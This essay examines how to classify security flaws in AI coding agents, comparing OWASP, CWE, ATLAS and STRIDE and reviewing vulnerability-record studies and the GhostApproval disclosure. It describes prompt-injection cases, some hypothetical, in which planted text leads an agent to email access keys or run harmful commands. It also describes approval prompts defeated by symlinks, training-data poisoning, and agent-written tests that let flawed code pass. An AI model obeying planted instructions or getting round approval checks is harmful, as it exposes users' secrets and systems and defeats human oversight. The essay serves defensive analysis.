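Suppose a company asks a coding agent to summarise the design documents in a repository. The developers gave the agent a ready-made extension that can also change files and send email. A contractor's document contains hidden instructions to collect any access keys the agent finds and email them to an outside address, and the agent does so.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a similar case, in which an assistant that should only summarise incoming mail can also send it. The coding agent's leak falls under three entries in OWASP's current LLM list:

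- It is prompt injection because text in a document worked as an instruction. The company could screen documents before the agent reads them, though some planted text would probably get through.
- It is excessive agency because the agent could do more than its job required. A read-only extension would have stopped the theft even after the model followed the instruction.
- It is sensitive information disclosure because the keys reached an outsider. If the company had kept them out of the repository, the agent would have had nothing to send.

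The other lists classify the same incident differently. In the agentic list, it is goal hijack and tool misuse. An analyst using ATLAS would describe prompt injection followed by the collection and removal of the keys. In NIST's terms, it is indirect prompt injection to extract private information. Cisco's list has one entry for indirect prompt injection and another for sending data out through an agent's tools.

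CWE would also cover this case fairly well, since an analyst could use CWE-1427 for the prompt and CWE-250 for the unnecessary privileges. But OWASP's "excessive agency" is broader than CWE-250. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as the three main causes of excessive agency. An agent has too much autonomy if it can take a high-impact action without anyone confirming it.

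The difference would matter if the agent's job included emailing its summaries to clients. The agent would then need all its permissions, so CWE-250 would no longer apply, but OWASP's entry still would because nobody had to approve the message. This is strong evidence that the separate lists cover something CWE lacks, but weaker evidence that they must stay separate, since MITRE could add a CWE entry for actions taken without the human approval they need.

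### Whether overlapping entries spoil the counts

The stolen keys also show why critics object to overlapping entries. One company might record the theft as prompt injection because that was the cause. Another might record it as disclosure because that was the harm, and a third might count it under all three entries. Their annual totals would differ even if their incidents were identical.

CWE has a milder form of this problem, since a chain of weaknesses gives one vulnerability two labels. The AI lists make it worse by mixing causes, methods and results. ATLAS is supposed to contain only techniques, but *SoK* (2026), a survey that breaks prompt injection attacks into their parts, found that some ATLAS names for agent attacks describe how the attack reaches its target, while others describe what the attacker wants.

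Cisco tries to avoid double counting by assigning each technique to one main objective. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because many techniques serve several objectives. For example, they file prompt injection that spreads between agents under goal hijacking, but an attacker could use it to steal data or gain privileges. They also use the code AITech-1.3 for multi-agent prompt injection in the main text and for goal manipulation in the appendix.

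Comparisons over time are also difficult because OWASP's labels change between editions. In its 2025 LLM list, LLM03 meant supply chain risk and LLM06 meant excessive agency. In the 2026 list, LLM03 means excessive agency and LLM06 means unbounded consumption, so a label without its year could mislead. OWASP also widened some entries, such as the one on hidden context, which used to cover only a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A rise in that category might come partly from the broader definition.

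OWASP's own figures show how hard incident counts are to interpret. For the 2026 edition, it collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Mend.io reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. OWASP gave the incidents a quarter of the weight in its ranking and a vote of practitioners the rest. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on the incidents alone.

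OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but if a low count can reflect good defences, counts cannot rank risks unless somebody also measures the effort put into stopping each one. Labelling may also explain part of the gap. A theft that began with a planted instruction could easily enter a database as a disclosure, because the missing data was what the victim noticed.

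Supporters of separate lists can reasonably reply that the lists are mainly for planning defences. For that purpose, three entries for one incident are useful because they point to three places where a team could have stopped it. When the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it mapped the attackers' steps to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that they relied on. Blocking one of those techniques can disrupt many attacks.

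The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports from its own work that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick. It suggests using ATLAS for threat modelling, in which a team works out how somebody might attack a system so that it can prepare. MITRE has also used ATLAS to write practice attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, so that defenders can test whether their protections work.

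The reply is less convincing for the OWASP lists, because a top ten is also a claim about which risks matter most. OWASP now supports that claim partly with incident counts, so it cannot dismiss questions about how it counts. A simple improvement would be to count each incident once and attach every label that applies. OWASP could then report the share of incidents that involved each risk, such as prompt injection or disclosure, and the shares could add up to more than 100%.

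That would make counts comparable within one edition of one list. Comparing counts across lists is harder, even with a guide to matching entries. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including CWE, ATLAS and the agentic list, and OWASP (2026) has announced a separate "crosswalk" between its guidance and other security frameworks. These guides can help an analyst find the techniques in one list that relate to a risk in another. They cannot convert 50 cases of excessive agency into a number of ATLAS techniques, because each case may have involved one technique, several, or no attacker.

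## The case for sorting threats by lifecycle stage and data path

Suppose a tennis club's only developer used a coding agent to build its small website for booking courts. The agent left out a check on who made a booking, so any member can cancel anyone else's. The label CWE-862 (Missing Authorization) fits this mistake well, and the developer can fix it in a few minutes, but the label doesn't show how the mistake got into the code.

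Perhaps the developer's specification never mentioned that only the person who made a booking may cancel it. Or the agent may have read a web page where a stranger had planted text telling it to omit such checks. In that case the developer should limit what the agent reads, and the tool's vendor may be able to make the agent harder to mislead. Or somebody may have planted faulty examples in the model's training data long before the club wanted a website, a problem that only the model's maker can fix at the source. The site needs the same repair in each case, but unless the right party also deals with the cause, the mistake could return in the developer's next project or in other people's.

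The best argument for the data-path view is that tracing a threat's route from entry to harm also identifies who could stop it, because somebody controls each step. OWASP's three entries for the stolen access keys suggested three defences, but they didn't establish who should provide each one.

### Two lifecycles

The booking site's lifecycle runs from requirements to maintenance. The coding agent has a separate lifecycle, in which its makers collect data, train a model, package it with other software and issue updates. The club's developer has no control over the training data, which the model's maker collected before the project began. The vendor may also replace the model while the site is in maintenance.

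Published taxonomies often merge the two lifecycles or cover only one. In *Security and Other Risks Related to LLM-Based Software Development*, Lyashkevych, Lyashkevych and Shuvar (2025) add 20 categories of language-model risk to ten traditional ones and spread them over eight stages. They put training data poisoning and prompt injection under requirements analysis, and supply chain risk and the exposure of confidential information under development. They are writing about software that contains a language model, such as a chatbot, and a team that trains its own model might well choose its data while working on requirements. That placement would mislead the tennis club, because nobody can poison the agent's training data by tampering with the club's requirements. It is also unclear whether a stage is where a risk enters or where a team should start planning for it.

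*A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) covers only the model's lifecycle. It sorts 17 vulnerabilities into training, inference (when the finished model responds to inputs) and deployment (when developers build it into applications). Poisoning falls under training, prompt injection under inference, and risks from outside tools and libraries under deployment. Of the papers it reviews, 39 concern inference, 18 training and only 10 deployment. The connections between models and other software are therefore the least studied, though they matter a great deal for an agent that runs commands.

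*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest separation. It distinguishes work on the model from work on the software around it, and development from operation, which gives six phases. Planning and system development concern the software; data engineering, model development and integration concern the model; and operation involves both. The paper lists six threats to development, mostly poisoning and supply chain attacks, and 46 to operation. It also assigns 47 defences to phases. For example, checking where data came from belongs to data engineering, and asking a person to approve risky actions belongs to operation.

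Here too, "the software" means the application that contains the model. For the tennis club, that application is the coding agent, since the booking site has no model inside it. All the agent's work on the site, from requirements to maintenance, takes place during the agent's operation phase, which a scheme with a single lifecycle cannot show.

NIST's guidance *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is organised around practices and pays more attention to who must act. It addresses three groups: producers of models, producers of systems that use them, and organisations that acquire those systems. In the example, these are the company that trained the model, the agent's vendor and the club. The guidance suggests that the parties sign an agreement stating who is responsible for each task, such as confirming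 the integrity of training data before using it.

The guidance covers work on the model, from finding data to integrating the model into other software, but excludes deployment and operation, where Moia and colleagues found most of their threats. It also doesn't distinguish AI-generated code from human-written code, on the assumption that developers should check all code before using it. It is therefore more useful to the agent's vendor than to the club. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits even for model producers, because a model's final weights exist only after training and its maker may be unable to trace everything that shaped them. They advise producers to document the parts that secure development practices don't cover.

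### Drawing the route that data takes

Threat modelling is a way to look for dangerous routes through a system before anyone attacks it. A team draws the system and asks what could go wrong at each point in the drawing. A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. On the booking site, members are external entities, the program that accepts bookings is a process, the database is a data store, and a member's request is a data flow. Many teams also mark where data crosses from a less trusted party to a more trusted one.

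STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, gives the team six kinds of threat to look for:

- Spoofing: somebody books a court under another member's name.
- Tampering: somebody alters a stored booking.
- Repudiation: a member denies having cancelled a booking, and the site has no log to settle the matter.
- Information disclosure: members' email addresses leak.
- Denial of service: a flood of requests makes the site unusable.
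- Elevation of privilege: an ordinary member gains an administrator's powers.

The method also links these threats to elements of the diagram, so a team looking at a data store, for example, considers information disclosure.

The same diagram can show a coding agent as a process. Data flows into the agent from the developer, the repository, web pages and bug reports, and out to the command line. A planted instruction appears as a path from a stranger, through the agent, to a command. STRIDE has no single class for that path. When an agent reads a malicious email and carries out a hidden instruction, Moia and colleagues label the risk with four of STRIDE's six classes: tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The classes help a team think of possible harms, but the diagram is more useful for finding where to stop them.

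It is uncertain how well this works in practice. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tried three AI-specific methods on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. Even this system needed a diagram with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers compared each method's findings with the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list.

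All three methods found risks of poisoning and of disclosing sensitive information. Only the method that used threat lists based on STRIDE missed prompt injection. None found excessive agency, improper handling of the model's output, or supply chain risk, even though the company relied on an outside provider's model. One method confused the two lifecycles and devoted much of its analysis to attacks on models, which was less relevant to a company that doesn't develop its own.

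Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred the only method that came with its own software tool. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To use any of the methods regularly, they wanted templates, short training sessions, integration with their task tracker, and clear ownership. The request for clear ownership limits the case for the data-path view, because a diagram shows who must act only if someone labels each element with an owner.

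The study covered one system, and the developers judged the methods from the report without applying them. A coding agent would probably be harder to diagram than the email system, whose main data flows are known in advance, because the files and web pages an agent opens can vary from run to run. A team could draw everything the agent has permission to reach, which would make the diagram larger but less likely to omit a data path.

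### One web service from requirements to maintenance

The tennis club's site can show what such an analysis looks for at each stage. The events below are hypothetical.

During the requirements stage, the developer gives the agent a folder of emailed suggestions and asks for a list of features. One email, from someone outside the club, contains hidden instructions to add a public page with every member's contact details, a form of attack called prompt injection. The instructions take effect when the developer approves the list without noticing the addition and the agent starts work on it.

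At the design stage, the site has to connect to the club's membership database. The developer shows the agent a configuration file that contains the database password, and the agent sends the file to the model provider. The threat here is secret leakage. No untrusted data has come in, so the control belongs at the point where private data leaves the club.

The agent then writes the code for cancelling bookings but omits the ownership check, so this is a case of insecure generated code. The untrusted data is a member's request to cancel somebody else's booking, and it becomes an action when the server cancels that booking.

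During the build, the agent adds a stranger's package that creates calendar invitations. The package poses a supply chain risk before anyone has sent an invitation, because it runs a script during installation with the developer's permissions.

The insecure code passes testing because the agent also writes the tests, and in each one a member cancels their own booking. The developer has set up the project to release any version that passes its tests, so the system treats a pass as approval and acts on the agent's unchecked work.

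During deployment, a setup script that the agent wrote copies the key for the club's server into a log that anyone can read, which is another case of secret leakage. The leak becomes an action when a stranger uses the key and the server accepts it.

During maintenance, the agent reads bug reports from a public form, and instructions planted in one of them lead it to run a harmful command. This is prompt injection again, but here the planted text leads to an action at the command line, where an approval step or narrower permissions could stop it. Around the same time, the vendor switches the agent to a new model, which may follow planted text more or less often even though nobody at the club has changed anything.

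Training data poisoning does not enter at any of these seven stages. It could explain the missing check, but the attacker would have acted during the agent's lifecycle, so the table includes both lifecycles. Each cell gives one typical way for a threat to enter or have an effect. A dash means there is no typical route, though the threat may still be possible.

| Stage | Prompt injection | Insecure generated code | Training data poisoning | Supply chain risk | Secret leakage |
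|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent:** data collection | – | Flawed public code enters the data | Attacker plants material | An outside supplier's data is unsafe | Published keys enter the data |
| **Agent:** training | Model learns too little resistance to planted text | Model learns flawed habits | Model learns the planted behaviour | Base model from another maker contains a backdoor | Model memorises keys |
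| **Agent:** packaging | Vendor lets the agent act without approval | Vendor leaves out a code scanner | – | Vendor includes a malicious plugin | Vendor leaves a key in the product |
| **Agent:** updates | New model follows planted text more often | New model has new flawed habits | Attacker submits false user feedback, which the vendor uses for retraining | Intruder tampers with an update | Vendor retrains on users' private code |
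| **Site:** requirements | Planted text in an emailed suggestion | Specification omits a security rule | – | – | Developer uploads private documents |
| **Site:** design | Planted text in online documentation | Design has no access checks | Agent recommends an unsafe design | Agent recommends an unsafe component | Developer shares a file with a password |
| **Site:** coding | Planted text in a borrowed file | Code omits an ownership check | Planted pattern appears in the code | Agent copies code from an unsafe project | Agent writes a key into the code |
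| **Site:** build | Planted text in a package's instructions | Build settings turn off a protection | – | Package runs a harmful script | Key goes into the finished program |
| **Site:** testing | Planted text in an error message | Tests repeat the code's mistake | Tests never trigger the planted behaviour | Testing tool is malicious | Test files contain real members' data |
| **Site:** deployment | Planted text in a setup guide | Settings expose the database | – | Ready-made server image is unsafe | Key appears in a public log |
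| **Site:** maintenance | Planted text in a bug report | A repair adds a new flaw | New code repeats the planted pattern | Package update is malicious | Agent quotes a key in a public reply |

### When one threat enters at several stages

Most columns of the table are nearly full, so neither the stage nor the threat identifies the other. A classification by stage alone would group very different problems and separate similar ones.

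The published taxonomies also have difficulty assigning each threat to a single stage. Lyashkevych and colleagues place each category at one stage, but also assume that every risk has at least eight identifiers, one for the way it appears at each stage. De Maio and colleagues divide private data leakage among all three of their phases. A model may memorise the data in training, an attacker may extract it during inference, and a deployed application may expose it through its logs. They conclude that weaknesses can cascade from one phase to the next and should not be studied in isolation. Moia and colleagues list most kinds of poisoning as threats to development, but note that attackers can also poison a working system through user feedback.

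The overlap also affects totals. Lyashkevych and colleagues propose provisional formulas in which the exposure from a risk to one component is its probability multiplied by its impact:

exposure = probability × impact

They add these figures for all the risks and components at each stage, then add the stage totals, with further weights, to get a figure for the whole system. A risk present at three stages therefore contributes three times. That is reasonable for a measure of exposure, since something could go wrong at each stage, but the total does not show how many different risks the system has.

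A supporter of the data-path view can answer that a single incident usually has one entry point, even if that type of threat may have many. The planted bug report entered during maintenance, through a public form, and passed through the model to the command line. A malicious package update may also enter during maintenance but takes a different route, so recording both the stage and the route distinguishes the two. The AI stages in CWE 5.0 do not record the route. The route is essential for LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities because attackers can exploit these only through something a model generates or decides.

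Some incidents will still involve several stages. In *LLMs in DevSecOps*, Chitraju and Pritom (2026) sorted 21 studies of language models used for security work by giving each study one primary stage and noting any others. Analysts could do the same with incidents if they agreed on a rule for choosing the primary stage, such as the stage where the attacker's material first enters.

That rule does not help when there is no attacker. The missing ownership check might have come from a vague specification, bad habits the model learned from public code, or deliberate poisoning, and the faulty code could look identical in all three cases. The developer may never find out who should have acted. Reviewing the code and testing it with a second member's account would catch the mistake whatever its origin, so the developer should do both without waiting to learn the cause.

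The data path also doesn't identify the flaw at the step where the harm occurred. Two planted bug reports could enter at the same stage and follow the same path but exploit flaws that need different fixes, so a record of the path still needs a CWE label.

Finally, somebody has to be able to reconstruct the route, which requires a chronological log of what the agent read, what the model produced and which commands the tool ran. If the club kept only the finished code, it could find the missing check, but probably not the web page that led the agent to leave it out.

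## What published vulnerability records show and leave out

If the existing-categories view is right, ordinary CWE entries should describe most of the AI-tool flaws in published vulnerability records. If the separate-list view is right, some of those flaws should fit no CWE entry, or fit one that omits something important. If the data-path view is right, the same few routes from outside text to harm should appear repeatedly in the records.

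In four recent studies, conventional flaws outnumber those that depend on a language model, but estimates of the share specific to such models range from about 1.4% to 18.5%. All four studies share a limitation, because a flaw enters the records only if someone reports it and someone else, often the vendor, agrees that it is a vulnerability.

### Old weaknesses in new packages

GitHub publishes advisories about flaws in open-source packages. An advisory names the package, gives a severity rating and usually cites at least one CWE entry. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 by searching for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "mcp" (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools). They found that of the 133 affected packages, 84 were mainly for running or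 coordinating language models, 16 were general tools often used alongside models, such as databases, and 33 had little to do with models. Those 33 packages accounted for 35 advisories, so about one in eight keyword matches was irrelevant.

The advisories cited 99 different CWE entries. The most common was CWE-94 (code injection), with 24 advisories, followed by CWE-77 (command injection) and CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data), with 22 each. Six of the ten most common entries are among the 13 general weaknesses in MITRE's April view of AI products. Of the other four, three let an attacker force a program to waste time or memory, and one is SQL injection. The researchers found no evidence of a new kind of implementation mistake.

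This supports the existing-categories view, though less strongly than it may seem. Advisory writers have to choose from existing CWE entries, so they would probably file a new kind of mistake under the closest one, and counting the labels wouldn't show how well they fit.

Shifat and colleagues also drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the packages linked to language models. Two of them read how an attack would work in each advisory and independently matched the advisory to one or more categories in the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows which CWE entries most often accompanied each OWASP category.

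| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 | Most frequent CWE entries, with number of advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | CWE-78 (9), CWE-306 (6), CWE-77, 94 and 502 (5 each) |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | CWE-77 (8), CWE-78 (5), CWE-94 (3) |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | CWE-77 (5), CWE-79 (4) |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | No entry with 4 or more |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 | CWE-770 (5) |
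| Improper Output Handling | 12 | CWE-77 (4), CWE-78 (3) |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | CWE-502 (4) |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | No entry with 4 or more |

Command injection (CWE-77) appears with four of these categories, and prompt injection appears with both command injection and cross-site scripting (CWE-79), so analysts can't infer either kind of label from the other. Shifat and colleagues conclude that analysts need both lists. GitHub's advisory format has no field for the model's role, so the researchers had to determine it by reading.

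Of the 18 advisories in the sample that involved prompt injection, 13 also involved improper output handling, excessive agency or both. Typically, outside text steers a model, the program trusts the model's output, and that output reaches something that can run a command. This pattern is fairly good evidence for the data-path view, although it comes from a small number of advisories.

The supply chain risk figure needs more caution. Every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other people install, so the annotators could have applied this category to nearly all of them. The category accompanied 37 different CWE entries, so a developer can learn very little from it about what went wrong. The poisoning figure can also mislead, because four of the seven advisories cite CWE-502, which is a different problem from planting false examples in training data.

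### Flaws that cannot be exploited without a model

A flaw in a package for language models may have nothing to do with how the model behaves. For example, an attacker might access private files by sending a badly formed file path to the package's web server, without the model running. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, set out to separate such cases from LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only through the model.

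The study began with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. A search for those components in three public databases returned 2,888 unique records. Five security researchers labelled each record independently and then settled their disagreements. They traced the attacker's input through the program and left a record out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was unclear.

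Huntr also covers general machine-learning and computing software, and 2,772 of the 2,888 records had nothing to do with language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were conventional flaws in software that uses language models. The other 41 were LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which the researchers divided into five types.

| What happens to the model's output | Records |
|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
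| The program runs it as a database query | 7 |
| It selects a tool, or the values passed to a tool, for a privileged action | 7 |
| The program displays it as unsafe page content | 4 |
| A parser or similar component handles it unsafely | 3 |

These types describe where the output goes, so they are close to what a supporter of the data-path view would record. The CWE labels on the same 41 records are much more uniform. Four injection entries (CWE-94, 89, 74 and 77) account for 65.9% of them. CWE-74 is a broad class, so in some cases the analyst either found no more specific entry or did not look for one.

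All 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities were fixed in the software around the model, which is consistent with keeping the existing categories. But the fixes were larger, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the 75 conventional flaws. Ma and colleagues also tested five AI repair tools, each with four language models. On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 10.8 percentage points less than for the conventional flaws.

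One of the failures shows that a familiar label such as SQL injection may not be enough to choose a fix. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, the program ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use this to create files. The usual remedy for SQL injection is to keep outside text separate from the query, which would not help here because the model writes the whole query. An AI tool's attempted fix rejected queries containing certain words, but this also blocked harmless queries. The developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action.

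The tests replayed fixed examples of malicious output instead of using a live model, so they show how hard the surrounding code is to repair, but not how often an attacker could get a model to produce such output.

The study is less clear about severity. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities were rated critical. In the abstract, this share is 15.5 percentage points higher than for other flaws in language-model software and 30.3 points higher than for conventional software. In the body of the paper, the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The body's figures are probably more reliable because they come with a breakdown by dataset. But with only 41 records, changing a single rating would move the critical share by 2.4 points.

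### Why estimates run from 1.4% to 18.5%

The 41 records are 1.4% of the 2,888 that Ma and colleagues began with. The much higher figure comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They gathered 4,157 reports from seven sources and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, had 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects. They classed 98 of these, or 18.5%, as specific to language models:

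- 54 concerned the handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources.
- 24 arose because a program did not check a model's output before using it.
- 16 affected platforms for managing and monitoring models, mostly through poor access control.
- 4 affected systems that train a model across several machines.

The most common cause, with 28 cases, was unsafe deserialization when a program loads a model file. Wang and colleagues count these cases because model files are characteristic of this kind of software, but Ma and colleagues would not, because the attacker's code runs before the model has generated anything. Wang and colleagues also include the 16 platform flaws, which they acknowledge come from traditional methods of attack, because the flaws now affect work with language models.

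Only the 24 cases of unchecked output come close to the LLM-in-the-loop definition. They make up 4.5% of the 529 vulnerabilities, so most of the gap between the two studies disappears once both use a similar definition. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which records each study started with. If Ma and colleagues had divided their 41 cases by the 116 records related to language models, they would have reported 35%.

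The widest survey, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), covers about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Because that is too many to read by hand, Maugeri built a system of AI agents to classify them, in which one agent proposes a category and another criticises the choice. The system classed 1.57% of the records as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and the rest, 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks on AI itself.

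| Study | Records used as the base | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | About 128,000 CVE records of all kinds | Attacks on AI itself | 0.52% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 records for components on huntr | 41 that need a model to be exploited | 1.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, language-model software only | 116 records | The same 41 | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues, unchecked output only | 529 vulnerabilities in language-model projects | 24 | 4.5% |
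| Wang and colleagues, full definition | The same 529 | 98 | 18.5% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 sampled advisories | 18 that involve prompt injection | 18% |

The last two rows look alike only by coincidence, since one mostly covers problems with files and access and the other covers prompt injection. Commercial figures can be broader still. Trend Micro reports 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025 alone, more than Maugeri's system found in the period from 2021.

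The narrow counts, which cover attacks that a model takes part in, are the most useful for classification because conventional labels are most likely to leave something out in those cases. They are a small minority of the records, but common enough to need proper descriptions. They don't justify replacing CWE for AI software in general.

The four studies are also not fully independent. Wang and colleagues took 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities from huntr, and Ma and colleagues took their list of components from the same platform, so both samples reflect what one company pays people to look for. All the studies except Maugeri's cover only open-source software, so they miss many widely used coding assistants. None of the four can show how often AI tools write insecure code, because vulnerability records don't have to identify who or what wrote the code.

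The number of records also doesn't show how many people are exposed. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language-model services that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. A few popular projects, such as Ollama and Open WebUI, accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services, so a single record for one of them may matter more than dozens for obscure packages.

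### Which AI flaws qualify for a record

The studies could count only flaws that somebody had accepted as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". That is broad enough to include a model that follows a stranger's instructions, at least if its maker meant it not to. Several more specific rules from 2024 affect AI tools:

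- **Filters:** getting past a detector should not normally count, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A vendor that promises to block a certain kind of planted text is therefore more likely to get a record than one that promises nothing.
- **Settings:** an insecure default should count, but a well-documented change by an authorised user should not. An agent that runs every command without approval could qualify if the vendor ships it that way, but not if the developer turned approval off.
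- **Sabotage:** a CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to be malicious. This could cover a package or model with a backdoor, but the CNA is free to decide otherwise.
- **Combined causes:** conditions that cause harm only together should count as one vulnerability. Planted text, an unchecked output and excessive permissions may therefore produce a single record.
- **Fixes:** a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix is available. This weakens the argument from NVIDIA that a record needs something discrete for a developer to repair.

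CNAs still have to decide how these rules apply to models. In December 2024, a board member called for clear limits soon, because outside organisations might otherwise decide what counts, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). The program's AI Working Group then asked its members which cases they would give a CVE number. The CVE Program (2025) described the answers as "surprisingly mixed". If specialists disagreed about the same cases, records from that period must partly reflect which CNA received each report.

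By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI in them. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) say it covers unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, among other issues. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The four studies found the same, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because CNAs may tend to reject reports about model behaviour. If they do, the records will contain few flaws in models however many exist.

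Individual companies set further limits. OpenAI (2025), a CNA, excludes model behaviour such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its maker's restrictions) from its CVE policy and directs safety reports to separate channels. The policy does not name prompt injection. If planted text made an agent send out private files, that could count as model behaviour or as a breach of confidentiality, which the policy does cover.

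OpenAI also generally gives CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, probably because customers cannot install a fix there. Microsoft and Google, however, have begun publishing CVE records for cloud flaws that require no action from customers. Much of a coding assistant may run on the vendor's servers, so the same flaw in two assistants could get a CVE record for one but not the other because their vendors have different policies.

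Some reports never reach a decision. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. A researcher who finds a way to mislead an agent may therefore have no official place to report it, or no indication that the vendor would accept the report.

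*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security are "doomed to fail". That seems too strong, since those processes produced records and fixes for the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. But one of the unsolved problems the paper identifies, who owns a vulnerability, is real and can arise even when the flaw itself is an old one.

### One report and six vendors

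In early 2026, the security company Wiz told six vendors about a flaw it called GhostApproval. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026) lists the affected tools as Amazon Q Developer, Anthropic's Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A malicious repository could use a symbolic link, which makes one file path lead to a different file, to make a sensitive file on the developer's computer look like an ordinary project file. In several of the tools, the agent asked for permission to edit the harmless-looking file but changed the sensitive one.

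Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published its findings on July 7. Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our threat model" because it considers users responsible once they trust a directory and agree to the change.

The table in Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists CVE numbers for only two of the six vendors, Amazon (rated high severity) and Cursor (rated critical). Under the CVE rules, products that have the same flaw but do not share the faulty code should get separate numbers, so there should be up to six records if Wiz's account is entirely correct. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz is not a wholly detached judge.

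Anthropic's argument has some support, because developers already take responsibility when they run a stranger's build script. It is less convincing when the approval prompt hides a link's real destination, because developers can't weigh a risk they can't see. Wiz suggested a conventional remedy in which the tool would work out where a link leads before asking for approval, and warn the developer if the file is outside the project.

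CWE has long had an entry for following links unsafely, CWE-59, so the lack of records did not result from a gap in CWE. Google had fixed the flaw, but Wiz's table still marked Google's entry "Pending", and Augment and Windsurf had stopped responding. Only Anthropic's refusal came from a disagreement about whether the vendor or the user is responsible for a misleading prompt. A separate AI list would not have settled that disagreement, but a diagram of the data path might have clarified it by showing what the developer saw and which file the agent changed.

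CNAs can record approval failures when they agree that the product is at fault. In an August 2026 entry listed by CIRCL, a crafted prompt could bypass the step in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools where a person approves code before the agent runs it. The summary uses the wording of CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, so readers can tell that a model was involved.

### What happens to records after publication

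Even an accepted flaw may get a record with little detail. Since NIST narrowed its analysis in April 2026, it has labeled records that meet none of its three priority criteria "Lowest Priority" and has not scheduled them for analysis. A flaw in a new open-source agent could easily fall into this group. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, but they first have to know that the record matters.

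The change also affects older records. NIST could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST has moved every unanalysed record published before March 1, 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which it will revisit only as resources allow. Coding agents became common while the backlog was growing, so many of the records future researchers most need may lack NIST's labels.

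A CVE Program pilot for AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software may partly make up for this. For an initial six months, the program requires these companies to have a person validate each finding and to provide complete CWE labels. It also recommends that they record the conditions an attack needs, such as particular settings or a login, but it does not ask them to record whether exploitation depends on a language model. The companies are not allowed to assign CVE numbers to flaws in products from vendors that are themselves CNAs, so the pilot would not resolve a dispute like the one over GhostApproval.

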